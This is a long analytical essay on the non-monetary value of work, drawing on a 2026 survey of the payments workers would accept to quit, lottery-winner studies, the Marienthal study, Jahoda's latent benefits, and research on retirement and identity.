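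Suppose a worker earns $40,000 a year. If $28,000 a year is just enough to make her leave, the non-monetary side of her job is worth minus $12,000 a year to her. If she turns down $48,000, it is worth more than $8,000 a year. Jacobs accepts that for someone whose job gives her a sense of meaning that nothing else could, the figure might be practically infinite, in which case no payment would be enough.

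In the formula, a cleaner with debts accepts less than a lawyer to leave her job because extra money brings her more satisfaction, which makes *a* larger. Suppose that, pay aside, both get ten more units of satisfaction from working than from staying at home. If an extra $1,000 brings the cleaner two units and the lawyer half a unit, the cleaner will want $5,000 on top of her wage to leave and the lawyer will want $20,000 on top of theirs, although both would lose the same ten units.

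The formula treats F as fixed, although it depends on what other people do. Being at home on a weekday is more fun if your friends are home too, and less embarrassing if many of your neighbours are. A worker's replacement income today is therefore the amount that would compensate them for leaving work while nearly everyone else keeps working. It could be quite different if most people had stopped.

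### What workers in four countries would accept

Jacobs worked with the polling organisation More in Common, which surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in June and July 2026, about 2,000 each in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. The survey asked the 7,106 who had jobs whether they would quit if they were guaranteed an income of 60% of their current salary and kept their health care, pension and paid leave. The offer then rose in steps of ten percentage points to 120%.

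| Income on offer | On a $40,000 salary | Workers who would have quit by then | Non-monetary value of the job to someone for whom this is just enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of salary | $32,000 | just over half | −$8,000 |
| 90% | $36,000 | about 65% | −$4,000 |
| 100% | $40,000 | about 75% | 0 |
| 120% | $48,000 | 80% | +$8,000 |

Most workers would give up their jobs for less than they earn. Those who accepted one of the offers wanted 76% of their salary on average. Raising the offer from 80% to 100% of salary persuades more than a fifth of all workers to accept, but raising it from 100% to 120% persuades only about another twentieth. Those who still refuse do not seem to be holding out for a few thousand dollars more.

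Because the offers stopped at 120% of salary, nobody knows what the remaining fifth of workers would have accepted, and the average for the whole workforce depends heavily on that figure. Jacobs calculates that the average would be 87% of salary if they had all settled for 130%, and about 101% if they had held out for double their pay. A government could in principle buy everybody out for less than the present wage bill in the first case, but not in the second. A uniform payment would suit few people in either case. At 100% of salary, it would give most workers more than they would have accepted and leave a quarter of all workers worse off by their own reckoning.

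The survey also asked people how important various features of work were to them, from salary to a sense of purpose, and Jacobs sorted workers into four profiles by what they rated highest. The largest group, a third of the total, valued the work itself, for its purpose, the chance to learn or the contribution it made to society. The others put pay, company or recognition first. National differences were large. In the United States 38% of workers had the pay profile, against 19% in Denmark, where losing a job costs people less. Neither income nor the kind of job made much difference. People who valued the work itself made up about a third of low, middle and high earners alike.

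### Why people who like their jobs would leave for less than their pay

About three-quarters of the workers whom Jacobs classified cared most about something other than pay, and about three-quarters of all workers would quit for their current salary or less. Both results can be true because, in the formula, replacement income depends on the difference between J and F. A nurse might value her patients and colleagues at $10,000 a year and still want to leave if seeing her children after school and sleeping properly were worth $22,000 to her. Although she loves her job, its non-monetary value compared with life outside it is minus $12,000.

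A worker who values her job may also expect to keep some of what she values about it after she leaves. When the survey asked people how they would spend their time if they lost their jobs and received a basic income, 57% of those who valued the work itself chose volunteering or caring for someone. Among people who worked mainly for the pay, 79% chose leisure, such as rest, hobbies or travel. If these plans are realistic, many workers could get a sense of purpose without being employed, as defenders of the income-only argument hope. But people who plan to volunteer may not follow through.

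Many workers also intended to keep working. Even in the pay group, 39% said they would look for other paid work or start a business, as did 55% of people who valued recognition most. That second group was the cheapest to buy out. At least half of those in it who accepted any offer took the first one, at 60% of salary. Jacobs suggests that they saw the income as a floor from which to try for something better. Someone who takes $24,000 a year to leave a $40,000 job, and then finds another job at $30,000, ends up with $54,000. The amount she would accept to leave this particular job is therefore little guide to what she would want for never having a job again.

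A guaranteed income is also more secure than wages, which stop when a firm closes or a worker falls ill. A cautious person might therefore prefer a certain $36,000 to an uncertain $40,000 even if she had no complaints about her work. As some evidence of this, workers in the survey who thought AI was more likely to replace them within ten years were willing to leave for less, regardless of what they valued about their jobs. Jacobs warns that pessimism could explain this link, since gloomy people may both expect the worst from AI and ask for less money.

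The contradiction also arises partly from how the workers were sorted. Nearly a third of the classified workers had given their top rating to two or three kinds of reward. Jacobs classified them by whichever of those top ratings was rarer among workers in general, so people who rated pay and purpose equally highly were often counted as valuing purpose. The survey therefore does not show that three-quarters of workers care more about something else than about money, since many of them care a great deal about both.

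People's reasons for working were a poor guide to how much money they would want to stay at home. After Jacobs adjusted for income, occupation, country and other differences, people who valued the work itself wanted only about two percentage points more of their salary than people who worked for the pay, or nearly six points in an estimate that includes those who refused every offer. On a $40,000 salary, that is between $740 and $2,300 a year. The groups differed more clearly in how many people refused, at 23% of those who valued the work itself and 14% of those who worked for the pay. The people in that 14% say they work mainly for the money, yet they would turn down 20% more of it to stay at home. Either they get more from their jobs than they realise, or they had some other reason to refuse.

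One such reason might be that they expect a pay rise, though this probably doesn't explain most of the refusals. A trainee solicitor on $40,000 would be foolish to accept $48,000 a year for life if she expects to earn $150,000 by the age of 40. If many people reasoned like this, young workers would have asked for the most, because they have the most rises ahead of them, but they asked for the least. Among those who accepted an offer, the average was 73% of salary for people under 30 and 78% for people aged 55 and over. High earners were also about as likely as low earners to refuse every offer.

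### How far to trust the answers

The survey posed a hypothetical choice, and Jacobs thinks that people may exaggerate how attached they are to their jobs when they don't have to act on their answers. They could just as easily underestimate that attachment. Someone worn out by work may imagine life on a guaranteed income as a long holiday, but the enjoyment and relief may not last for years.

Starting the offers at 60% also hides how little some people would accept. Someone who would leave their job for 30% of their salary is recorded as wanting 60%, so the true average among those who accepted is below 76%, by an unknown amount. Because the offers kept rising, people may also have turned down amounts they would otherwise have accepted, if they guessed after the first few questions that a better offer was coming.

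The Indian results need particular caution because the online sample was very unlike the Indian workforce, with 77% of respondents holding degrees and 84% in white-collar jobs. Nearly 29% of the Indian respondents refused every offer, compared with 16% to 18% in the other three countries. A more accurate estimate for rich countries is therefore that about one worker in six, rather than one in five, would refuse 120% of salary.

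A more basic limitation is that the survey offered people a choice, which the call-centre agent did not get. She might be content to leave for $28,000 a year at a time she chose, but might not be content with the same income if her manager told her on a Friday afternoon that a machine would replace her on Monday. She might feel humiliated, or miss the chance to say goodbye to people. People who leave work by choice fare much better than those whose employers push them out, so replacement incomes from a survey like this probably understate what it would take to compensate somebody for dismissal.

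### What lottery winners do

Lottery winners give some idea of how people behave when the money is real, but psychologists had long asked about this hypothetically. In 1955 Morse and Weiss asked 401 American men whether they would keep working if they inherited enough to live on comfortably, and 80% said yes. Hüffmeier and Zacher's *The basic income* reports an average of 76% across 22 later studies. But in studies that asked for more detail, only 38% said they would stay in the same job. Another 38% would work somewhere else or under different conditions, and 21% would stop working.

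Three-quarters of people would stay according to these figures, whereas three-quarters of Jacobs's respondents would leave. Much of this difference disappears once we separate leaving a job from leaving employment. Only 38% would keep their present job after a windfall, so most would leave it, as most of Jacobs's respondents said they would.

Real lottery winners are even more inclined to work than people who only imagine winning. Chan and colleagues report that 85% to 89% of winners kept working in several American and Swedish studies. In one of them, Arvey and colleagues surveyed 117 American winners and found that 100 were still in regular paid jobs. Only 9% of the winners they contacted had replied, and those who had stopped working may have been less interested in a questionnaire about employment. However, Cesarini and colleagues used Swedish administrative records, which do not depend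 on who replies, and Hüffmeier and Zacher describe those results as largely comparable.

This doesn't necessarily cast doubt on the workers who told Jacobs that they would quit for 80% of their pay, because a lottery prize comes on different terms. Jacobs's respondents would get the guaranteed income only if they left their jobs, whereas a lottery winner who keeps working has both the prize and her wage. For the worker on $40,000 who would leave for $28,000, working is worse than not working, apart from the pay, by an amount equal to $12,000 a year. If she wins a modest prize, she still has good reason to keep working, because the job pays $40,000 and $12,000 would be enough to make up for the burden of doing it.

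A very large prize can change her mind, because extra money matters less to someone who already has plenty. Suppose an extra dollar is worth only a quarter as much to her after the win. It would now take $48,000 a year to make up for the same burden, and the job pays $40,000, so she quits. In the formula, *a* has fallen while J and F have stayed the same. Arvey and colleagues found, as this predicts, that winners of bigger prizes were more likely to stop working. Winners who were satisfied with their jobs, or who saw work as central to their lives, were less likely to stop.

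The size of the prize therefore affects what we can learn from winners who keep working. The average prize in the Swedish study that Chan and colleagues cite was a little under $400,000 in today's money. That is ten years' pay for someone on $40,000, so a winner of 35 who kept working may still have needed the income. Financial need is a much weaker explanation when people with several million dollars keep working for a wage. In one American study, the winners who stayed in work had won $5.2 million on average, and a $40,000 salary is less than 1% of that. A few very large jackpots may have pulled up the average, but some of these people must have been getting something from their jobs that they could not get, or did not expect to get, by staying at home.

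Most winners did change how they worked, though. Many of the Swedes took unpaid leave for a few weeks at a time, and others cut their hours. Chan and colleagues report that winners use about 11% of their prize money over a lifetime to work less. On $400,000 that comes to $44,000, or a little over a year's pay for our worker on $40,000, spread across the rest of her career. Hedenus found that Swedish winners were more likely to quit, take leave or reduce their hours if their work was physically hard, they had no say over when they worked, they got no training or they did not like their colleagues.

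Jacobs's survey offered no such option, so someone who would have preferred a three-day week had to choose between working five days and none. This may have been true of some of the fifth of respondents who refused 120% of their salary. A teacher who would not stop teaching for $48,000 a year might give up Mondays and Fridays for $12,000, because she would still teach her classes and see her friends in the staff room on the other three days.

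## Structure, contact and purpose: benefits that come with a job

A teacher who drops to three days a week still has lessons to prepare and colleagues to see. If she stopped working altogether, she would have to find her own reasons to get up in the morning and her own people to talk to. In the 1930s, a team of psychologists from Vienna studied a village where nearly everyone was in this position at the same time.

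### What the researchers saw in Marienthal

Marienthal lay about twenty miles south-east of Vienna and depended on one textile factory, which closed in 1929. The researchers worked there from November 1931 to May 1932, when unemployment affected about three-quarters of the families, according to the University of Graz's *The Marienthal Study*. Lazarsfeld, who directed the team, explains in *An unemployed village* (1932) that they gave out clothes and ran sewing and gymnastics classes, taking notes as they did so, to avoid turning up as reporters. The women liked the sewing but disliked keeping household accounts, so the team eventually made keeping accounts a condition of attending the class. By the end they had records on 478 families, life histories of 62 people and time sheets from 80 (Migrant Knowledge, 2020).

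Mass unemployment led the people of Marienthal to do less of almost everything, whereas many socialists of the time had expected it to make workers rebel. Borrowing from the free library fell by half. People stopped reading newspapers that cost them nothing and left political organisations that charged no subscription.

The men's use of time was the biggest surprise. In *Marienthal* (1933), Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel describe how the team watched the main street from a window and counted how often people stopped. About two-thirds of the men stopped at least twice, but only a sixth of the women did. Of 100 men, 88 wore no watch. One man's time sheet allowed an hour for waking his sons and another for a 300-yard walk home, and described the end of his morning only as "In the meantime midday comes around." The researchers thought that a man with unlimited time has no reason to do anything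 before lunch that he could do after it, and so he often doesn't do it at all. They didn't attribute time sheets like this one to trouble with paperwork, because the same families kept their household accounts well.

The women's days were fuller because they had households to run on very little money. The book calls them "merely unpaid, not really unemployed". This unpaid work was enough to structure their days, which counts against treating Marienthal as proof that people need employment.

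Marienthal was also desperately poor. People lived on about one Austrian schilling a day, half of all suppers were just coffee and a little bread, and relief payments shrank the longer a person was out of work. Lazarsfeld sorted the villagers by attitude. The 14% he called unbroken averaged 34 schillings a month, the 47% who were resigned averaged 30, and the 39% who were broken averaged 23. Some unbroken families may have had more money because they had kept the energy to look for it. Even so, we cannot learn from the village how people would have fared if they had lost their factory jobs but kept their wages.

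Marie Jahoda, who wrote most of the book, thought that work itself was the remedy. She went back in late 1933 and found that the new dictatorship was pushing unemployed people into a labour service. She detested the regime but defended the scheme, writing to Lazarsfeld that "only the provision of any work could counter the resignation". (Nearly ninety years later, Austria tried a job guarantee in the same place.)

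### Jahoda's theory and Fryer's reply

In the early 1980s Jahoda turned what she had seen into a theory. People take a job to earn money, which she called its manifest function. But a job also has five latent benefits, which nobody designed it to provide: time structure, social contact, collective purpose, status and identity, and regular activity. Paul, Scholl and colleagues (2023), in *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health*, explain how she thought losing each one harms people.

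Schools and then employers set people's timetables from early childhood, so most adults never learn to make their own. When they lose that timetable, their days become chaotic and they feel bad about wasting them. A job also brings regular contact with people outside the family. Jahoda thought that even people with happy families need this, because a household alone gives them a narrow view of the world.

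Collective purpose is the feeling of being useful to others and taking part in something larger than one's own life. Jahoda believed that people can find it in almost any job, and that life without it loses its meaning. Status matters because people need others to value them, and nearly every job earns more respect than unemployment. She also thought that regular activity keeps people well, but that most of us are idle unless somebody sets us goals.

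The theory makes two separate claims. The first is that people need these five things to stay well. The second is that only employment reliably provides enough of them. A choir also meets at fixed times and brings people together, but its members don't lose pay if they stay at home. On Jahoda's view, the compulsion that people dislike about jobs is part of what makes jobs good for them. She would expect the call-centre agent's wellbeing to decline at home even if the agent kept her full salary.

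David Fryer disagreed, seeing unemployed people as capable of organising their own lives unless lack of money stopped them. Financial strain restricts what they can do now and prevents them from planning, since someone who doesn't know whether she can pay the rent in March will not sign up for a course in April. Jahoda thought the men of Marienthal stood about in the street because nobody expected them anywhere, whereas Fryer's explanation was that they were poor and had no future they could count on. The unused library is a difficulty for him because the books were free, though a man who can't feed his children may not feel like reading. If Fryer is right, a secure income should spare the agent most of the harm.

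### Money and by-products compared

Creed and Macintyre (2001), in *The relative effects of deprivation of the latent and manifest benefits*, tested both theories on 248 unemployed people in Australia. Financial strain predicted their well-being better than anything else, which favours Fryer's theory. But including the latent benefits improved the prediction, which should not happen if only money matters. Status added most, followed by time structure and collective purpose. Social contact and regular activity added least. Chan and colleagues report that these two added nothing, whereas Creed and Macintyre write in their own summary that all five benefits contributed.

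Paul and colleagues found a similar ranking in a much larger body of evidence, pooling 106 studies, mostly from Australia, North America and western Europe. The first two columns of numbers below show, in standard deviations, how much more of each benefit employed people reported than unemployed and retired people did. A gap of 0.94 means the average employed person scores higher than about 83% of the unemployed, and a gap of 0.39 means higher than about 65%. The last column shows how strongly each benefit is associated with good mental health when the other five are held constant.

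| Benefit | Employed compared with unemployed | Employed compared with retired | Separate link with mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Money | 0.73 | no clear gap | 0.20 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | no clear gap | 0.15 |
| Regular activity | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Collective purpose | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 1.05 | 0.05 |

Multiplying each gap by the strength of its link with mental health gives a rough idea of how much each benefit matters. For the unemployed, the products add up to a shortfall in mental health of about 0.46 standard deviations. Money accounts for about a third of this, status for a quarter, time structure for a fifth and purpose for a sixth. Contact and activity together make up less than a tenth. On these figures, a payment that fully replaced the agent's wage would remove only about a third of the harm.

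That estimate probably understates the effect of money. Someone who can't afford to go out sees fewer people, and someone in debt may lose standing with the neighbours, so part of the effect that the calculation attributes to contact and status may come from being poor. The calculation also assumes that the benefits cause good mental health, but the influence could run the other way, since a depressed person is likely to feel useless and friendless whatever his circumstances.

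Researchers have partly answered this second worry. *The role of satisfaction with occupational status, neuroticism, financial strain* reports that money and the latent benefits still predicted distress among unemployed people after controlling for neuroticism, a lasting tendency towards gloom and anxiety. Bähr, Batinic and Collischon (2022), in *Heterogeneities in the latent functions of employment*, cite a study that surveyed people six times and found that those who got a job gained latent benefits and became less distressed.

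In their own survey of 9,303 people in Germany, Bähr and colleagues found that the six benefits together account for 68% of the link between unemployment and poor mental health. Status had no separate connection with people's satisfaction with their health, although it matters in most other studies. All the answers come from a single year, so the researchers do not claim to have found causes.

Aitken, Cannon and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Work*, pooled data on almost 70,000 people and found that money and the latent benefits other than activity explained the whole difference in distress between people with and without jobs. Only money, purpose and status helped explain the difference in life satisfaction, and they explained only part of it. A person without a job might therefore be about as distressed as an employed person with as much money and equally full days, but would still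 tend to be less satisfied with her life.

### How much harm unemployment does

Researchers broadly agree that unemployment harms people, even if they disagree about why. *Unemployment impairs mental health* (Paul and Moser, 2009) found that unemployed people were about half a standard deviation worse off than people with jobs on measures including depression, anxiety, self-esteem and life satisfaction. Psychological problems affected 34% of the unemployed and 16% of the employed.

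Some of this gap could be a selection effect, because people who are already depressed may be more likely to lose a job and slower to find another. Paul and Moser found that this effect exists but is weak. Studies that follow the same people over time and studies of factory closures both indicate that unemployment causes distress. *Mental health effects of unemployment and re-employment*, a review of studies that tracked people over time, estimates that mental health improves by 0.19 to 0.27 standard deviations when people find work, though it rates the certainty of this evidence as low.

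Most people get used to what happens to them, including divorce and widowhood, but unemployment seems to be an exception. What Works Wellbeing's *Unemployment, (re)employment and wellbeing* (2017) describes a study of 24,000 people in Germany whose life satisfaction fell when they lost their jobs, and who on average did not adapt. Their spouses became less happy too, especially wives. Some research finds that the damage outlasts unemployment, an effect psychologists call scarring. Chan and colleagues note that a recent American study with better methods cast doubt on this, but a German one using the same methods found effects lasting at least five years after people returned to work.

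Lost income does not seem to explain all of the harm that unemployment does to wellbeing. *The relationship between unemployment and wellbeing* (Gedikli, Miraglia and colleagues, 2022) combined data from 46 groups of people followed over time and found that the effect persisted after controlling for income. LSHTM's *Employment affects psychological wellbeing* reports the same result from a British study that adjusted for changes in income, education, age and physical health. In that study, losing a job harmed wellbeing more than finding one improved it.

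But controlling for current income doesn't account for how secure that income is. Suppose two women each receive $2,000 this month, one in wages and the other in unemployment benefit that runs out in June. A survey records the same income for both, but only the second is worried about her mortgage. Fryer could fairly attribute much of the remaining harm to such worries. The evidence on benefits is mixed. *Psychological and physical well-being during unemployment (2005)*, which combined 104 studies, found that the gap in mental health between people with and without jobs did not depend on how much benefit the unemployed received. Paul and Moser, however, found wider gaps in countries with weak protection for the unemployed.

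People's daily mood often holds steady after they lose their jobs, which is a problem for both theories. Chan and colleagues say this is partly because people without jobs have more time for leisure. Suppose the call-centre agent rates her feelings out of ten. On a working day, she rates her eight hours on the phone 4 and her other eight waking hours 7, so her average is 5.5. When she is out of work, she has more free time, but worry spoils it a little. She rates four hours of looking for jobs 4 and the other twelve hours 6, so her average is still 5.5.

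Jahoda's account of empty, miserable days would lead us to expect worse. But an unemployed person could still be suffering. She can spend a pleasant enough afternoon in the park and then sleep badly because she thinks nobody has any use for her.

Higher death rates are harder to dismiss as a matter of how people judge their lives. The Danish workers' death rate was 79% higher in the year their plants closed. Everyone at the plants lost their jobs, so poor health beforehand is unlikely to explain the difference. Hospital admissions for mental illness also rose, and other studies have found more cortisol, a stress hormone, in people who lose their jobs. However, many of the Danes must have found new jobs within a few years, so their 11% higher death rate two decades later is better evidence of the damage done by losing a job than of the effects of living without one.

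### Excellence, contribution and community

In *The goods of work (other than money!)*, the philosophers Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog ask what makes a job worth having besides the pay, whereas Jahoda asked what people need to stay well. They name four goods: excellence, social contribution, community and social recognition, the last of which belongs with identity and standing. Most people want at least some of these goods, and nobody can buy them.

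Excellence means developing a skill and using it to do something well, whether or not anyone notices. The young Karl Marx, lonely and unknown, could achieve it by working through difficult ideas. Social contribution means doing something others need, which may not take much skill. A gravedigger can see that her work matters even if she does it alone and gets no thanks.

Gheaus and Herzog use "community" to mean doing things together with people who treat one another more or less as equals, which is more demanding than Jahoda's social contact. The agent's angry callers would count as contact under Jahoda's theory, but they are hardly a community. Workers who make cheap ornaments might have one, especially if they can organise the work among themselves, while their manager might have none. Gheaus and Herzog think that bosses who constantly remind people of their low rank can destroy community.

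Gheaus and Herzog argue that people get these goods mostly through paid work because they have little time to pursue them elsewhere. Excellence takes years of practice, and someone with a full-time job and small children has no time for that outside work. If her job is dull and solitary, she may have to do without these goods. They conclude that justice requires a fair distribution of jobs that offer them, at least while people have to spend so much of their lives at work.

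That is a good argument for improving jobs, but it does not show that people without jobs would lack these benefits. The agent on a lifelong salary has forty free hours a week to learn the cello or help at a food bank. Gheaus and Herzog accept this, and say that shorter hours would weaken their case and that a basic income would weaken it considerably, since people could then afford to leave bad jobs.

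Shorter hours look promising for the latent benefits too. Among employed people in Bähr and colleagues' survey, purpose, contact and status hardly varied with hours worked. Part-time workers and people in "minijobs", which then paid up to €450 a month, reported more social contact than full-time workers. Only activity clearly rose with hours. So the teacher would probably keep most of these benefits on a three-day week, and perhaps on a one-day week.

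### Retirement, volunteering, hobbies and care

Retired people are the best test of whether people can do without these benefits, because most of them have an income and no job. Chan and colleagues report that over 90% of American retirees are satisfied with their lives. In one study, well-being changed little through retirement for about 70% of people, fell and then recovered for 25%, and steadily improved for 5%. The study found no group with a lasting decline, but it covered only people who lived at least about eight years after retiring, and the unhappiest may have died sooner.

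Yet in Paul and colleagues' data, retirees had only slightly more of Jahoda's five benefits overall than unemployed people did, and even less social contact. If all five were needs in the strict sense, we would expect most retirees to be unwell.

The table suggests why retirees fare better than the unemployed. Retirees are most deprived of activity and contact, which have the weakest links with mental health. They report nearly as much status as workers do and no clear shortage of money. The same multiplication gives retirees a shortfall of only 0.19, compared with 0.46 for the unemployed. Nearly half of the retirees' shortfall comes from a weaker sense of purpose. Choice also matters, since people whose employers or health force them to retire fare worse, and long-term unemployed people become more satisfied with life when they reach pension age.

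A 35-year-old call-centre agent can't simply copy retirees, because a retiree can look back on forty years of work and has friends who are also at home on weekdays. But retirees do show that people can live well for many years without most of what Jahoda thought only a job could supply.

Paul and colleagues found no significant difference between homemakers and employed people on any of the five benefits, and students came close. They suggest that both groups get these benefits indirectly from employment, since students are preparing for jobs and many parents at home are on leave from one. That may well be true today, but it does not fit the women of Marienthal, whose days had a clear structure even after the factory closed. If a university can supply structure and purpose by imitating a workplace, other institutions might do the same for people who will never have a job.

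Volunteering is the most obvious alternative source of these benefits. Older people who volunteer tend to be more satisfied, healthier and mentally sharper, and to have a stronger sense of purpose. Chan and colleagues report that the benefits appear at one hour a week and grow little beyond two. They are greater when people do a variety of things and feel appreciated. According to Bähr and colleagues, longitudinal studies found that volunteering increased the latent benefits of purpose and contact in Germany, and of time structure and activity in Britain. This contradicts Jahoda's belief that people can get enough of the latent benefits only from a job.

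One or two hours of volunteering a week seems very little, though, and it is too little to give anyone's week its structure. Perhaps feeling useful even briefly helps a lot, particularly for someone who already has a pension and a settled routine. Or people who are well enough to volunteer may have been doing better to begin with. Either way, it would be rash to assume that two hours would do as much for a dismissed worker of 35 who has nothing else to get up for.

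Hobbies have a similar record and the same selection problem. Clubs, cooking and exercise are associated with less depression in old age, and the arts with better mental functioning. The results for caring for others are more mixed. Grandparents who babysit occasionally tend to have better mental health, but those who raise their grandchildren are more stressed and worse off overall. In American and Chinese studies, grandfathers suffered more from this than grandmothers. Raising small children gives a grandfather a strict timetable, constant activity and a clear purpose. If he is still miserable, these things alone are not enough, and he may need rest and some control over his day more than he needs structure.

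Paul and Moser found that support programmes for unemployed people reduced distress by about 0.35 standard deviations among those who remained without a job. That is at least as large as the improvement seen when people find work, though the two figures come from different kinds of studies. This suggests that a good part of the distress can be treated without first finding everyone a job.

### Does retirement weaken the mind?

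Even contented retirees may lose some mental ability. Chan and colleagues report that retirement causes a decline in abilities such as memory, apparently because people who leave work stop exercising them. This is hard to establish because people may also retire because their memory is failing. Rohwedder and Willis avoided this problem by comparing countries whose pension rules lead people to retire earlier or later, regardless of the state of any one person's memory. They found that early retirement led to significant drops in mental ability, and later studies in the United States and Britain found the same effect.

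This may be the best evidence that people can come to harm without a job even when they are happy and have enough money. But mental effort is probably what protects memory, and jobs differ greatly in how much they demand. A retired packer who takes up bridge and local history may be using his mind more than he did at the factory. People who volunteer or take part in the arts also tend to have better mental functioning, although nobody has shown that these activities protect people as well as a demanding job does. The worry is greater for younger people, because if a few extra years of retirement make a measurable difference, someone who stops working at 35 has three more decades in which to decline, unless she finds something else that is mentally demanding.

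### Scripter on the transition

Some writers conclude that people will find better things to do than their jobs. The philosopher John Danaher argues that people can excel, contribute, find community and gain status through hobbies and voluntary work, but seldom do now because their jobs take up the time. The economist Daniel Susskind adds that work matters so much to us largely because we spend so much of our lives doing it, and that people in a society with fewer jobs would grow up caring about other things.

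Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, grants that this could be true in the long run. He is concerned about the years when many people have lost their jobs and most others still have them. He argues that other sources of meaning will exist then, but that many people will be unable to use them.

Part of the obstacle is social. Scripter draws on two business-school academics, Kim and Scheller-Wolf, who point out that a job gives people a platform, meaning the colleagues, equipment and organisation they need to achieve much. An unemployed engineer may have ideas for a bridge but no means of building one. People who lose their jobs may also come to see themselves as failures, because their neighbours will still measure success by careers.

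The other obstacle is people's own histories. Scripter argues that activities give meaning to a life partly because the person has built that life around them. Suppose driverless lorries replace truckers within a few years. Volunteering at a school might be as worthwhile as driving, but a man who has driven for thirty years and thinks of himself as a trucker can't simply decide to care about it as much. Like the carpenter who can't stop caring about furniture, he has limited control over what matters to him. He may eventually find a new purpose, but it could take years, and some people never find one.

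Most retirees leave forty-year careers without lasting unhappiness, which is some reason to be more hopeful. But they usually expect retirement, and everyone they know regards it as a normal stage of life, whereas the trucker would have neither advantage.

Scripter's argument also supports jobs less than it first appears to. If the government found the trucker a warehouse job, he would have a timetable and workmates again, but he would still have to build a new life around something other than trucking. For people like him, the argument favours slower change, or letting older drivers finish their careers while fewer young people enter the trade.

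Scripter's account is less useful for explaining how unemployment affects the young. Chan and colleagues report that the lasting psychological damage from unemployment may be especially severe for people who go through it in their youth. Yet on Scripter's account, a 23-year-old whom no call centre will hire should have less to lose than the trucker, because she has no career to mourn. Unlike him, she may reach 30 without having had the chance to find out what she is good at.

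## Identity: work and social standing

By the time a woman whom no call centre ever hired turns 30, plenty of people will have asked her what she does for a living. The question is mostly small talk, but it is awkward for her because people judge her by the answer.

People discussing work use the word "identity" for three separate things. The first is how a worker sees herself. A long-serving trucker thinks of himself as a trucker even on holiday. The second is the rank that other people give an occupation. Jacobs describes several competing ladders of prestige, so people who admire practical skill may rank a plumber above a lawyer, while others may rank him well below. The third is standing as a contributor, or being seen as doing one's share. A hospital cleaner ranks low on most ladders, but nobody accuses her of living off other people. An heir may have high status and still face that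 accusation.

### What a payment could supply

If the phone company paid the call-centre agent her old salary for life, the money would do little directly for her self-image. She would have the time and money to train as a potter or a nurse, but she would still have to come to think of herself as one.

Money helps more with social rank, because people often judge one another by what they can afford. A lawyer who lost her job but kept her full salary for life could keep her house and car. But rank is relative, so a basic income that pays everyone the same amount would not raise anyone's rank. It also would not replace the respect that a good electrician gets from other electricians.

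Of the things a job provides, the standing of a contributor is the one a payment is least able to replace. A payment may even make the recipient seem like a dependant if the neighbours think they are paying for it. Chadi and Hetschko found that people become much less satisfied with their income when they lose their jobs, and suggest that one hidden benefit of a job is the identity of someone who earns a living. The finding is weak evidence for this, because people who lose their jobs usually lose income too.

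Yet pensioners also live on payments, and few people call them idle. Chan and colleagues note that many societies regard retirement as a reward for having done one's share. People may therefore respect one person and despise another who receives the same payment, depending on whether they think the recipient should be working.

### Retiring from unemployment

When a man of 60 who has been out of work for three years retires, his daily life changes very little. But he is now a pensioner rather than unemployed, and nobody expects a pensioner to have a job. In *Changing Identity*, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011) studied people like him to separate the effect of the norm to work from the other effects of joblessness.

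They started from an economic theory of identity by George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton. In this theory, one part of a person's satisfaction depends on goods and free time. The other part, I, depends on how well the person lives up to the norms for their social category. People of working age are supposed to have a job, so

I(working age, job) > I(working age, no job)

Retired people have no such norm to meet, so they lose nothing by not working:

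I(retirement age, no job) = I(working age, job)

When an employed person retires, the part of her satisfaction that comes from identity should stay the same, because employment and retirement contribute equally to it. An unemployed person who retires has as much free time as before and about as much money, but he is no longer expected to work, so his satisfaction should rise.

The data came from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which interviews about 20,000 people every year and asks how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. Between 1984 and 2009, 696 participants retired after at least two years of unemployment and about 2,100 retired from a job. All of these retirees were at least 50 and said they did not intend to work again.

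People who retired from a job were as satisfied with their lives afterwards as before, at 7.2 on average. Among the long-term unemployed, the average rose from 6.1 to 6.5 when they retired and then stayed at about that level. About 43% of them became more satisfied and 27% less, while among people retiring from jobs the two shares were equal. By comparison, getting married raises life satisfaction by only about 0.2 points, according to the researchers' article for the economics website VoxEU. The least satisfied gained most. About a fifth of the unemployed rose by more than one point, from an average of only 4.3 before retiring, though people who give an unusually low score one year tend to give a higher one the next year anyway.

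Their average household income, adjusted for household size, rose by 6%, from €1,208 to €1,283 a month, and they felt a little healthier, but neither change explains much of the rise in satisfaction. Satisfaction did not rise more among people whose incomes rose more, and the researchers estimate that better health would explain only about 0.04 points of the increase. Their daily routine also stayed much the same, so Jahoda's latent benefits, such as time structure and social contact, are unlikely to explain the rise.

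*Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) concludes that lost identity explains the non-financial harm of unemployment "at least to some extent". The study covers 2,314 people and estimates the gain from escaping the norm at between 0.18 and 0.35 points, compared with people retiring from jobs. The 2011 version concluded that failing to meet the norm was "solely responsible" for the lasting harm of unemployment. That claim is too strong, because a person can gain from escaping the norm and still miss having a timetable or colleagues.

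Even after retiring, the formerly unemployed were about 0.7 points less satisfied than people who had retired from jobs. Much of that gap probably existed before they became unemployed. In the 2011 paper, the 258 people who still had jobs three years before they retired had an average satisfaction of 6.31 in that last year of work, 6.25 while they were unemployed and 6.61 in retirement.

These figures don't fit the theory well. If breaking the norm lowers satisfaction by a third of a point, satisfaction should have fallen by about that much when these people lost their jobs, but it hardly changed. They may already have been unhappy in jobs they were about to lose. When the researchers compared each person's own answers over more years, unemployment lowered satisfaction by 0.25 to 0.3 points, which is closer to the later gain.

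### Job search, the benefits office and a secure income

Retirement also ends the job search and the rejections that come with it. People who had looked for work in the four weeks before their last interview gained about 0.4 points more from retiring than people who had not, although that estimate is imprecise. Relief from job search therefore probably matters, but those who kept looking may also have been the ones most ashamed of having no job. People who had stopped looking also gained from retiring, even though they had no search to end.

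Pressure from the benefits office is harder to rule out as an explanation. Officials can question an unemployed claimant's efforts and savings, but they mostly leave pensioners alone. This pressure was lighter for this age group in Germany, because between 1986 and 2008 unemployed people aged 58 or over could draw benefits without having to accept job offers. But some of them received means-tested benefits until they retired, and may simply have been glad that nobody would inspect their finances again.

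A pension is also more secure than unemployment benefit because it lasts for life. The study does not control for that security, so Fryer's explanation, that money worries are the cause, remains possible here too.

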